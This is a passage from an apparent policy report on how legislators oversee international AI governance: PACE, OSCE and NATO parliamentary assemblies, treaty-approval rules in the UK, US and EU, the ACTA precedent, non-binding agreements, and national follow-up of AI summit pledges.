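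Bergamini (2026) warns in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* that a country with super AI would threaten its rivals as no country has before, and that the system might be impossible to control. She suggests nuclear treaties as a possible model. She also cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines and an October 2025 statement whose signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. She thinks commercial pressure adds to the danger, because investors expect quick returns and companies may release products before testing them properly.

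Bergamini says much less about how a moratorium would work. Neither the report nor the resolution contains a threshold at which development would have to stop, a way to check that companies had stopped, or a condition for resuming. The moratorium does not appear in the report's conclusions. She also classifies all current AI as "narrow", able to perform only specific, limited tasks. That description was out of date by 2026, when general-purpose models wrote software, proved theorems and worked as agents. It makes super AI seem more remote than it may be, which weakens her case for acting soon.

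PACE also wants Europe to take the lead in shaping new applications, remove barriers to innovation and become more tolerant of "controlled risk-taking". A government could support both these aims and a ban on the most dangerous research, but the resolution does not define the boundary between them. The word "consider" helped make this combination acceptable, because a state that considers a moratorium and rejects it has done what PACE asked.

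Even so, a plenary of legislators from many countries voted for this text, whereas the IPU's autumn 2026 warnings about extreme risks came from its office-holders and staff. PACE members can cite their own assembly's vote when they ask a minister about superintelligence, although they will have to supply the details of a moratorium themselves.

### A global overseer without a parliamentary organ

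PACE also asked all states to consider creating a multilateral body "dedicated exclusively to overseeing AI technologies". The body could set common standards and a regulatory framework, and coordinate the work of other organisations. Bergamini argues that rules seldom cross borders as technology does, and that a few companies have more money than many states and operate in too many countries for any single state to hold them to account.

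The proposal resembles the AI Global Authority in Democracy Without Borders' plan but lacks the AI Assembly that would supervise that authority. The resolution provides for "all interested stakeholders" to take part and does not mention legislators. This omission is odd for a parliamentary assembly, particularly one that had asked two years earlier for a role in following a much weaker treaty. PACE insists in the same resolution that democratic oversight must cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, but does not specify who would oversee the new body. It also leaves open how the body would relate to the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, both of which Bergamini describes in her report.

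PACE advised national parliaments to give AI priority in their debates, for example by setting up permanent committees on it. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration contains a similar recommendation. Such committees could question their own ministers about the global body's work. But if the body met in private, as many boards of international organisations do, dozens of committees would each depend on their own government's account of the same meeting.

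Governments do not appear to have responded publicly to either proposal. The Council of Europe's own news item, *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026), mentions neither the moratorium nor the global body. PACE could have required a reply from the Committee of Ministers by adopting a recommendation, as it did alongside Bergamini's resolution in 2020, but in 2026 her committee proposed only a resolution. A recommendation would have needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and Resolution 2662 passed with 91 votes for and three against.

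## The OSCE and NATO assemblies and networks of individual legislators

PACE could at least give its opinion on an AI treaty, but the parliamentary assemblies of the OSCE and of NATO, the North American and European military alliance, have none to examine. Their members adopt resolutions, appoint a colleague to follow the subject and try to persuade ministers. These assemblies deserve attention because they deal with security, and most international rules on AI exclude defence.

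### The OSCE PA and the governments it advises

The OSCE has 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. They work mainly through political commitments, not treaties, and decide by consensus. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (OSCE PA) goes back to the 1990 Paris summit, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundestagsdelegation reist zur Herbsttagung der OSZE PV nach Andorra* (2026). Its 323 members come from national parliaments and adopt declarations by majority vote.

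Because the assembly votes by majority, its members can adopt texts that their governments could not. In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *The Hague Declaration and Resolutions* (2026), they demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Ukraine. OSCE governments could not adopt such a text, since Russia is one of them and could block it. But governments can easily ignore a majority text, because none of them has agreed to it. The members describe their declaration as "views" offered to the OSCE's ministers. Unlike PACE's opinions on treaties, these views do not delay any decision.

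The members can also question the OSCE's leadership. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Versammlung der OSZE in Den Haag* (2026), the Secretary General and the Chair, the Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis, were due to take questions at the July 2026 session. The OSCE PA's President, in turn, addresses the Permanent Council, where the governments' ambassadors meet. The British reply to his appearance in September 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Supporting Ukraine and defending OSCE principles*, praises the assembly's work on Ukraine and its election observation but does not mention AI.

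The US Congress is absent from the IPU and PACE but takes part in the OSCE PA, so American members can take ideas from its debates straight back to Congress. El Periòdic d'Andorra's *La diplomàcia parlamentària de 51 països es donarà cita a Andorra* named Senator Sheldon Whitehouse among the speakers for the October 2026 meeting, though in the session on energy rather than the one on AI.

### Three years of texts on AI

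The table separates the OSCE PA's general advice on AI from the passages that come closest to oversight of governments. For the 2023 and 2024 declarations, it uses the members' summaries in their 2026 resolution.

| Text | General advice on AI | Closest to oversight of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver Declaration, 2023 | Close gaps in the rules on cyberthreats and the military use of new technologies | Train legislators in coding and AI to strengthen democratic oversight |
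| Bucharest Declaration, 2024 | Adopt AI rules centred on human rights | Set clear oversight standards for how AI is developed and used |
| Resolution on AI and terrorism, 2024 | Criminalise terrorist uses, label AI-generated content, teach media literacy | Create independent regulators; make police use of AI transparent and accountable |
| Hague Declaration, 2026 | Protect elections and infrastructure from hybrid threats, which AI can amplify | Keep military AI under a responsible human chain of command, with legal review and testing |
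| Hague resolution on AI, 2026 | Act on jobs, health care, the environment, copyright and access for older people, among other subjects | Give human rights institutions access to information from public authorities and companies |

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2024) mixes the two kinds of request. Members called for "robust oversight mechanisms" to monitor the technology and identify ways terrorists might misuse it. They also encouraged governments to develop AI tools that detect terrorist activity, noting that such tools could search financial transactions and communications data. These tools would give security services a powerful new means of surveillance. The members wanted human rights standards for the tools but did not suggest that parliamentary committees should check how the services use them, although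 several national parliaments have committees for that purpose.

They did ask their own committee on terrorism to keep working on the subject. A year later its chair wrote in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Report of the CCT Chair* that the committee had continued to build on its 2024 AI work. This arrangement is better than that of the IPU's 2024 resolution, which put nobody in charge of follow-up.

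The texts also reach national legislatures. The Italian parliament received the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Dichiarazione di Bucarest* (2024) and *Risoluzione su « L’intelligenza artificiale e la lotta al terrorismo »* (2024) on 24 July 2024, three weeks after the Bucharest session, and printed them as separate parliamentary papers. An Italian legislator can cite them in a question to a minister.

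### The Special Representative

In September 2025 the OSCE PA appointed Federica Onori, an Italian legislator, as its Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence. Her *Report of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence* (Onori, 2026) lists five tasks: examining what AI means for security, human rights and governance, promoting debate among parliaments, keeping in touch with AI policymakers, monitoring AI's effects on democratic institutions, and advising the OSCE PA's President. The mandate gives her no right to documents, and no government has to answer her.

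Her first report, two pages long, covers the five months to February 2026. She spent much of that time finding out what the OSCE itself does with AI. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance* (2026) describes her January trip to Vienna, where the OSCE is based, to map these activities. She also spoke with the OSCE's conflict prevention and transnational threats staff, its media freedom representative and its economic office, among others.

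Her findings are the most useful part of the report for oversight. OSCE offices increasingly use AI, "in a decentralised manner", to help combat corruption and terrorism, give early warning of conflicts and analyse energy and climate data. An early warning system that misses a build-up of troops, or falsely reports one, could mislead 57 governments. Onori reports that the officials stressed human control and respect for human rights. She does not name the systems or say what they cost or who checks their results. These would be natural questions for a second visit, and the officials could answer many of them without revealing any state's secrets.

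Onori has argued for watching AI closely before writing more law. "Enacting law merely for the sake of it does not help," she told PACE's London conference in December 2025, as quoted in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative Federica Onori calls for co-ordinated parliamentary oversight* (2025). Her colleagues have been keener on legislation, requesting several new rules in each of the 2024 and 2026 resolutions. Her caution makes sense for an assembly that cannot legislate. But monitoring depends on information that companies and ministries often won't hand over unless a law requires it.

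Much of her other public work has concerned harm to individuals. She issued a statement on AI-enabled abuse of women and children, and in May 2026 she spoke in Brussels about deepfakes and "nudification" tools (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *In Brussels, Special Representative Onori addresses UN-organized forum on AI governance*, 2026). These problems are serious, but national parliaments already work on them, while few other people are in a position to ask how an international security organisation uses AI. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Reports* page lists a second report by Onori, from July 2026.

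### The Hague resolution and the committee that it proposed

The OSCE PA's fullest text on AI is the resolution it adopted at its session in The Hague on 4–8 July 2026. The first 11 of the resolution's 16 requests and proposals give advice on AI policy, from coding camps for young people to energy-efficient algorithms. None of these 11 would require a government to give its parliament new information.

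In the twelfth, the members go further and ask that national human rights institutions oversee the effects of AI on human rights. These institutions are independent public bodies that investigate complaints and advise governments. Governments would guarantee them "appropriate access" to information held by public authorities and private operators, within the limits of national law. This is the strongest request for oversight in any of the OSCE PA's AI texts, and it is more specific about access to information than the IPU's 2024 resolution. It assigns oversight to these institutions rather than to legislators, who could still use the findings.

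The resolution does not address agreements between governments. The members did not refer to the first Global Dialogue, which took place in Geneva during their session, or to the Framework Convention. Of the 20 states that have signed the convention individually, 17 are OSCE participating states, including the United States and the United Kingdom. A sentence asking those 17 to ratify it would have given members a specific request to raise at home.

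The members also proposed "considering the creation" of an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which would expand on Onori's work. Its tasks would be dialogue, exchanging good practice and comparing national rules. The wording does not commit anyone to creating the committee. Under the rules cited in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Ad Hoc Committees and Working Groups*, the Standing Committee may appoint such committees and set their mandate, membership and term. In late August 2026 the list on that page included committees on terrorism and migration but none on AI. The Standing Committee was due to meet again in October at a gathering in Andorra, and the programme still listed Onori as Special Representative. The Standing Committee does not appear to have created the AI committee since.

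A committee would have no more formal power than Onori has. It would mainly offer continuity, because the work would no longer depend on one person who also has a seat to defend at home. The OSCE PA faced this problem in October 2026, when its President, Pere Joan Pons, resigned after deciding not to stand in Spain's parliamentary elections, according to Report's *OSCE PA President Pere Joan Pons steps down* (2026). A Ukrainian legislator, Mykyta Poturaiev, replaced him, according to UA.News' *Nikita Poturaev was elected president of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly*, so Onori now has a different President to advise. The terrorism committee, by contrast, has existed since 2017, long enough to hold regular meetings, visit countries and present 23 reports. If the Standing Committee sets up an AI committee, it could improve on the proposal by also asking the committee to compare what participating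 states promise on AI abroad with what they report to their parliaments.

### Military AI, which other rules leave out

The two UN bodies on AI and the Framework Convention do not cover defence, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A legislator who relied only on these sources would learn almost nothing about AI in weapons, targeting or military planning.

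The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (NATO PA) tried to address this in Resolution 495, adopted in Montréal on 25 November 2024. The assembly brings together legislators from the alliance's member countries but is not an organ of NATO, and in a separate text its members had to urge NATO's leaders to acknowledge its "indispensable role" in their summit communiqué. Both texts appear in the assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024).

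In the preamble to Resolution 495, the members observe that most international and government efforts to regulate AI do not apply to defence, and that rapid innovation makes civilian oversight harder. They call for an international convention on AI in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They also affirm that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

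The ten requests that follow are less concerned with restraint. Members want governments to preserve NATO's technological lead, agree on technical standards so that allied systems work together, invest in start-ups and bring every ally up to a minimum level of AI use. They leave out the autonomous weapons convention and ask instead for continued support for "inclusive and universal norms and standards", which may or may not lead to a treaty. Allies that fear falling behind will not readily accept limits that their rivals reject. The members partly explain their own reluctance by noting that China and Russia are investing heavily in military AI under fewer democratic constraints, and that China attended a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI without endorsing its non-binding blueprint.

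On oversight, the members propose involving "military, civilian, and regulatory representatives" when armed forces adopt technology that also has civilian uses, but they don't list parliaments. None of their requests would require a defence ministry to tell its parliament which AI systems it has bought, how it tested them or what went wrong. This is a large gap, because the members had named weak civilian oversight as a problem.

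The OSCE PA's paragraph on military AI in the Hague Declaration is shorter but more useful to legislators. It calls for legal review, training, "rigorous testing and assurance", safeguards against civilian harm, and a responsible human chain of command. Before voting to fund an autonomous drone, a member of a national defence committee could ask whether lawyers have reviewed it, who tested it and under what conditions, and which officer answers for an attack on the wrong target. Control of the budget is more useful here than with summit declarations, because weapons are expensive and most parliaments must approve the money. If the minister refuses to answer in public on grounds of secrecy, the committee needs the right to hear the answer in private.

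The OSCE also has an arrangement between governments that could one day cover military AI. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, participating states agreed to exchange information about their armed forces, announce large exercises and accept inspections. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) discusses the link between the two subjects, which the OSCE PA's paragraph on military AI does not address. Inspectors could probably not verify AI the way they count tanks, because a state can copy or change software within minutes. States could still tell one another which kinds of decision they allow AI to make. Legislators could ask their ministers to propose this at the OSCE, although any state, including Russia, could block it.

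### Networks and forums without an organisation to oversee

Other groups of legislators work on AI with even fewer formal ties to the governments concerned. The BRICS Parliamentary Forum brings together delegations from the parliaments of Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the newer BRICS members. They included AI in the joint declaration they adopted in Brasília in June 2025. A month later, the BRICS leaders issued their own statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. Diplomats usually negotiate leaders' statements for months, so officials had probably settled much of the text before the legislators met. The forum is more useful as one of the few places where Chinese legislators discuss AI with colleagues, such as India's, who can vote a government out of office.

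The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a Global Parliamentary Network with a group on AI. Governments based the Framework Convention's definition of an AI system on the OECD's definition. Members of the group can hear from the officials who draft such texts and exchange experience with each other, but they do not vote on the OECD's work. Some attend on behalf of another assembly. For example, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) approved a delegation to the network's Paris meeting of 11–13 March 2026. Members gain mostly knowledge, and its effect on later laws or decisions is difficult to trace.

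The UN Development Programme, which co-organised the IPU's Kuala Lumpur conference, has proposed a global network of legislators on AI. The IPU already runs exchanges on AI policy between parliaments, so the network would need to offer something the IPU does not. It could do so by letting legislators, including members of the US Congress, join as individuals without being chosen by their parliaments.

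Parliamentarians for Global Action already works in this way. It has more than a thousand members and began an initiative on AI in March 2025. The results of such work are hard to attribute because a legislator who asks a minister a good question rarely mentions who suggested it. Ratification of the Framework Convention would be an easier test. The network could choose some of the 20 signatory states, get a member in each to ask when the government will send the treaty to parliament, and publish the answers.

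## When a legislature must approve or be told of an international agreement

When the Framework Convention will reach the legislature may vary greatly between the UK, the US and the EU. National law, or EU law in the EU's case, determines whether legislators can reject a treaty, delay it or only read it, and whether anyone must tell them about a summit declaration.

| | Framework Convention on AI | AI summit declaration |
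|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Both Houses have 21 sitting days to object; the Commons can delay ratification repeatedly | No legal duty to inform Parliament |
| United States | Two-thirds of the senators present must consent, unless the president can treat it as an executive agreement | The government reports it to Congress only if it is significant or a senior committee member asks |
| European Union | The European Parliament had to consent, and did so in March 2026 | No vote for the European Parliament |

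### Twenty-one sitting days in Westminster

British ministers negotiate and sign treaties without Parliament's approval. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must then lay the treaty before both Houses, explain why they want to ratify it, and wait 21 sitting days before doing so. A day counts only if both Houses sit, so the period usually lasts more than a month.

If the House of Lords votes against ratification, a minister can override the vote with a written statement of reasons. If the House of Commons votes against it, the minister's statement instead starts another period of 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can object again. In theory, the Commons could block a treaty indefinitely by objecting repeatedly. It has never used this power, according to *Treaty scrutiny* (2025) by Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the Lords committee on international agreements until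 January 2026.

The government controls most of the Commons' time, and members cannot vote on a treaty without a debate. In *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an article in *The House* magazine, Goldsmith and the Labour MP Emily Thornberry describe how the government refused a debate on its agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, as well as extra time to scrutinise it.

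The 2010 Act covers only written agreements that are "binding under international law". The declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi therefore fall outside it, however important their content. The government's scheme to send asylum seekers to Rwanda shows the effect of this definition. Ministers first agreed it in April 2022 as a non-binding memorandum of understanding, so neither House had a vote under the Act. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Lords Committee expresses significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement* (2022) objected that the memorandum contained no safeguards a court could enforce. The government later replaced it with a treaty, and in January 2024 the Lords voted against ratification until further guarantees were in place. It was the only such vote under the Act, but the government still ratified the treaty three months later.

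In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman said non-binding instruments "are not about new policy". The Rwanda memorandum, however, was plainly about new policy. She also said she did not know how many such instruments she had signed in almost two years as a minister, and that it might take too long to find out how many the government had.

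If the government decides to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, Parliament will have 21 sitting days to object. But the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 sets no deadline for laying a treaty before Parliament after signature, so members cannot force the government to start the process. The UK's declaration on private companies would be harder to oversee, because it is not an agreement and changing it would not start a new 21-day period.

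### The American reporting test

The US president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents have mostly used executive agreements instead. These bind the country internationally but rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989.

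Treaties have since become rarer still. The Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 a year, while the first Trump administration sent five in three and a half years. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The Senate did approve the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2006. The Framework Convention would probably have to go to the Senate too, but it would face the difficulty Kerry described.

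Congress has responded to executive agreements mainly by demanding information. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the government to report them, and a December 2022 amendment extended this duty to "qualifying non-binding instruments". Each month the Secretary of State must send the texts to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. The State Department must also publish most of them, at least once every 120 days.

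The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* sets a two-part test. The text must involve a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity. In addition, either the text "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of either committee has written to the Secretary about it. The ranking member is the most senior member from the minority party, so the opposition can also trigger the duty.

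The New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, clearly passes the first part of the test, but it is less clear whether it passes the second. The State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), list several factors, including whether a text starts a significant new policy, affects the budget, requires changes to US law or is of public interest. The declaration mostly takes note of voluntary projects, so public interest is the only factor that clearly counts in favour of reporting it.

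In most cases, the rules also exempt texts that come from the regular work of the UN, the G20 and "similar multilateral or regional groupings" and become public within 30 days. The AI summits have no permanent organisation, but officials could easily argue that they count as such a grouping. The government therefore probably did not have to report the declaration. A future declaration that promised compulsory safety tests for frontier models would be much harder to leave unreported, because it would probably require new US law.

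A letter from a committee's chair or ranking member would remove the doubt. In April 2025, the ranking member of the Senate committee used this right to ask for the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. The following month, the State Department supplied diplomatic notes between the two governments.

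The text of a summit declaration is already public, so the main benefit would be the accompanying papers. The Secretary must state which new laws or regulations the government expects to need to carry out the commitment. An answer of "none" would be useful because it would suggest that the government does not plan to change much. The Secretary must also describe the legal authority for the text, but this has been less informative because, up to July 2026, the State Department used the same general statement about the president's power over foreign affairs for every non-binding instrument it published.

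The Act has three weaknesses for AI:

- Congress learns of a text only after governments have agreed it. The statute's definition includes instruments still under negotiation, but the State Department's rules limit the duty to report to finished ones.
- The Act exempts non-binding texts concluded under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The exemption depends on whose authority the government uses, not on the subject. The State Department did report a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the responsible military use of AI, but the Defense Department could agree on a joint AI project with an ally without reporting it under the Act.
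- Compliance is patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, has sued over late and missing publications, and in August 2026 a federal court allowed the case to proceed.

### What the European Parliament could change

Unlike the House of Commons, the European Parliament can stop the EU from joining some treaties with a single vote. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires Parliament's consent to several kinds of agreement, including those in fields where it makes law jointly with the Council. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) put the Framework Convention in this group because the convention covers much of the same subject matter as the AI Act, which Parliament and the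 Council adopted jointly.

In July 2025, the Council of the EU asked the European Parliament to consent to the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Two parliamentary committees recommended consent in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with eight abstentions. The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The resolution has only two operative paragraphs, one giving consent and the other instructing Parliament's president to inform the institutions and governments concerned.

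Governments had adopted the convention almost two years earlier, and members could only accept or reject it. In the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the two lead members, José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, noted that the convention, unlike the AI Act, does not explicitly require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. They still recommended consent. A refusal would not have added that requirement, and the AI Act would apply within the EU either way. The culture committee wrote to the lead committees calling for creators to keep full control over the use of their work, including in AI training, but its letter could not change the treaty either.

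Parliament could more easily influence how the EU itself applied the treaty. For example, members could have delayed the vote to demand a stricter declaration on private companies if the Commission had not already proposed applying the treaty's main chapters to them. Article 218 also entitles Parliament to information at every stage of a negotiation, so members can object before a text is final and remind negotiators that they will need Parliament's votes.

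That leverage largely ends with consent. The Council, acting on Commission proposals, will decide the EU's position when the Conference of the Parties adopts acts with legal effects, including its own rules of procedure. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, the EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join the convention alongside the EU. Their parliaments, which currently have nothing to ratify, might then vote on it.

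Most national debates on ratification are still to come. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify and ordered a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss parliament would then have to approve it, and opponents might be able to demand a referendum.

### The rejection of ACTA in 2012

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) shows that legislators can use a consent vote to block an international agreement. The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010 to set common standards for enforcing intellectual property rights, covering both counterfeit goods and infringement on the internet. They kept the drafts confidential, so much of what the public knew came from leaks.

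The European Parliament gained wider consent powers over trade agreements in December 2009, and it used them as leverage before there was a final agreement to vote on. In March 2010 members voted 633 to 13, with 16 abstentions, to demand access to the negotiating texts, and threatened to take the Commission to court. The negotiators published a draft the following month. They might have published it anyway, but the Commission now needed Parliament's consent to the final agreement.

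The EU and 22 of its member states signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in January 2012. Kader Arif, the member of the European Parliament responsible for reporting on ACTA, resigned from that role in protest at how the EU institutions had handled the agreement. Large demonstrations followed, particularly in Poland, and about 2.8 million people signed a petition against ACTA. Opponents feared that internet providers would have to police their customers. The Commission denied that they would, and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with fundamental rights.

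The European Parliament voted on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) before the EU Court of Justice had ruled on it. Parliament's trade committee recommended rejection by 19 votes to 12, and on 4 July 2012 the full Parliament refused consent by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The Commission withdrew its question to the court that December. ACTA needed six ratifications to enter into force, but only Japan ratified it.

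Parliament could reject ACTA but not amend it. Some members wanted stronger action against counterfeit medicines, but they could not keep those parts and remove the rules on the internet. Secrecy was only one reason for the rejection. The demonstrations also gave members a strong political reason to vote no. Few treaties attract that much attention, and the AI convention did not.

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) needed a majority in the European Parliament, but the Obama administration planned to join it as an executive agreement, without a new vote in Congress. Senator Ron Wyden argued that the president needed congressional approval, while the State Department maintained that an earlier intellectual property law was enough.

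### The growth of agreements without a vote

Had governments written ACTA as a non-binding declaration, the European Parliament could not have rejected it. Approval requirements thus give governments a reason to avoid treaties. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, provide the best evidence of how often the US government uses the alternative. (Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, is not the British peer.)

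No official collection existed, so the three law professors gathered public documents and sent information requests to more than twenty federal agencies. They found over 3,000 non-binding agreements, including formal ones from 34 agencies. Many of the agreements closely resemble treaties. Of the formal ones, 65% have rules on termination or withdrawal and 24% refer to settling disputes. The number of non-binding agreements rose over time, while binding executive agreements became less common.

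The professors' count is incomplete. The Defense Department, for example, identified 6,000 documents that matched their request but had released only several hundred. Better record-keeping or online publication could explain part of the increase, but nearly all the officials the professors interviewed also reported that their agencies were using such agreements more.

Most of the experts and officials surveyed in other countries described the same trend, although the Dutch respondent had seen no increase. In Mexico, 70% of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are non-binding. Governments use non-binding agreements partly to avoid a parliamentary vote, but also for speed, flexibility and confidentiality. Hathaway notes in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that negotiators may still prefer a binding text because they want a commitment they can enforce, possibly through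 national courts. Governments that wanted to inspect one another's AI developers would have good reason to want an enforceable commitment.

### Proposals for registers, reports and votes

The first step in most UK proposals is a list of what the government has agreed. The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, proposed a central register of all non-treaty arrangements made by British public authorities, with a public version that leaves out only classified ones. In *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025), the House of Lords International Agreements Committee proposed a register of only significant non-binding instruments, but also asked the government to send their texts to Parliament.

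Much then depends on what "significant" means. In 2021 the same committee suggested five grounds for reporting a text: political or economic importance, material obligations on people in the UK, effects on human rights, a direct link to a treaty, or significant spending. A declaration like Bletchley's would qualify for its political importance. But if ministers apply the criteria themselves, they can decide that a text is routine. In the American system, a single committee leader can overrule such a decision, and British reformers could easily copy this.

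A register should be feasible in the UK. Bradley and colleagues point out that the Foreign Office already tells departments, in its guidance, to send it all draft memoranda for clearance. Passing a law does not guarantee a register, however. Spain has legally required a public one since 2014, but the government had still not set it up when Bradley and colleagues published their study in 2023.

The Lords committee wants the UK Parliament's consent to be compulsory for significant treaties. A Commons committee went further in January 2024 and recommended express approval of all treaties, according to 6 Pump Court's *Jill Barrett’s witness evidence cited in ‘Parliamentary Scrutiny of International Agreements’* (2024). These reforms would let Parliament decide whether to approve the Framework Convention, but would not cover summit declarations. In the March 2026 debate, the government promised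 better notice of forthcoming treaties but ruled out new legislation.

A register of AI summit declarations would make old promises easier to find but would add little new information, since governments already publish the declarations. A short statement with each declaration would be more useful. It could list the promises that go beyond what the government was already doing, what they will cost and which minister is responsible. A committee could return to it before the next summit.

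### Would disclosure slow diplomacy?

Governments object that such duties would make them slower and less flexible. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments are useful because they involve "minimal procedural or other requirements". Baroness Chapman warned in the UK Parliament that compulsory votes on treaties would limit the government's freedom to negotiate. A committee that received hundreds of routine memoranda could also easily miss an important one.

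The strength of this argument depends on what legislators ask for. A report made after an agreement is concluded cannot delay its negotiation, a threshold of significance keeps the number of reports manageable, and exemptions can protect classified material. American practice since 2023 also suggests that reporting has a limited effect on diplomacy. The government has continued to conclude and report sensitive non-binding agreements, including a memorandum with Iran signed in June 2026. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody can count the agreements that officials abandoned or moved to an exempt department. Officials could also rely on spoken understandings. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the government to write down binding oral agreements, but it has no clear equivalent for non-binding ones.

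Delay is a much stronger objection to consent votes. A process like the EU's twenty-month ratification of the Framework Convention would last longer than the interval between some summits. The delay is easier to justify for treaties, because they can bind later governments. A difficult parliament can also help negotiators. Lord Goldsmith told the Lords that several members saw great value in being able to tell a trade partner that a demand "will not wash in Westminster".

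Advance notice is a middle option between requiring the legislature's approval and telling it afterwards. Secrecy is a weak objection to advance notice, because dozens of delegations have already seen a summit draft. A minister could show the draft to a committee in private, or at least explain the government's aims and the main disagreements without sharing the text.

In 2019, after a dispute over a non-binding UN agreement on migration, the Swiss government promised to consult members of parliament more often on such agreements and give them better documents, but said that tight deadlines and the number of agreements made it impossible to involve parliament every time. As host of the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva, it will have more control over the timetable than any other participant, so it could show parliament a draft before the other governments arrive.

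## How national parliaments have followed up the pledges of AI summits

Few laws require a minister to account for an AI summit declaration, so follow-up depends mostly on members of parliament asking questions. Their questions are more effective when they concern a promise with a deadline or a visible product rather than a statement of principle. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, has a long record of such questions, but the answers have been uneven.

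### Which promises can be checked

The table lists the main promises from the four summits. Its information on the first two comes from what British ministers and officials told Parliament, and its information on Paris comes from Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*.

| Summit | Who promised | Promise | Can a legislator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Governments | Make AI safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | No, the wording is too general |
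| | Governments | Support an expert report on the science of AI safety | Yes |
| | Nine AI companies and a group of governments | Test new models for extreme risks before release | Only if somebody discloses which models governments tested |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Yes |
| | 16 companies | Not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the company's threshold | Hardly, since the company decides this internally |
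| | Governments | Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before Paris | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | Governments | Narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable, cooperate on regulation | Hardly, since the aims are so broad |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Governments | Mostly take note of voluntary charters and platforms | Hardly, since there is little to carry out |

Governments kept their promise to produce a science report. Yoshua Bengio led the work, and an interim version came out in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

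Ministers in Seoul agreed to work out shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks", for example by helping someone acquire chemical weapons, and to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. The Paris commitments that Queen Mary University of London describes do not include any thresholds.

The companies' safety frameworks are harder to judge. OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had published theirs by the Paris summit. But each company sets its own thresholds and takes advice from governments only "as appropriate", so it could keep the promise by publishing a weak framework.

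### Bletchley and Seoul in the House of Commons

The British government told parliamentarians about the Bletchley summit six weeks ahead, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) of 19 September. Governments agreed the declaration on the first day of the summit, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They had presumably settled most of the text beforehand, so parliamentarians who wanted to influence it had to act in those six weeks.

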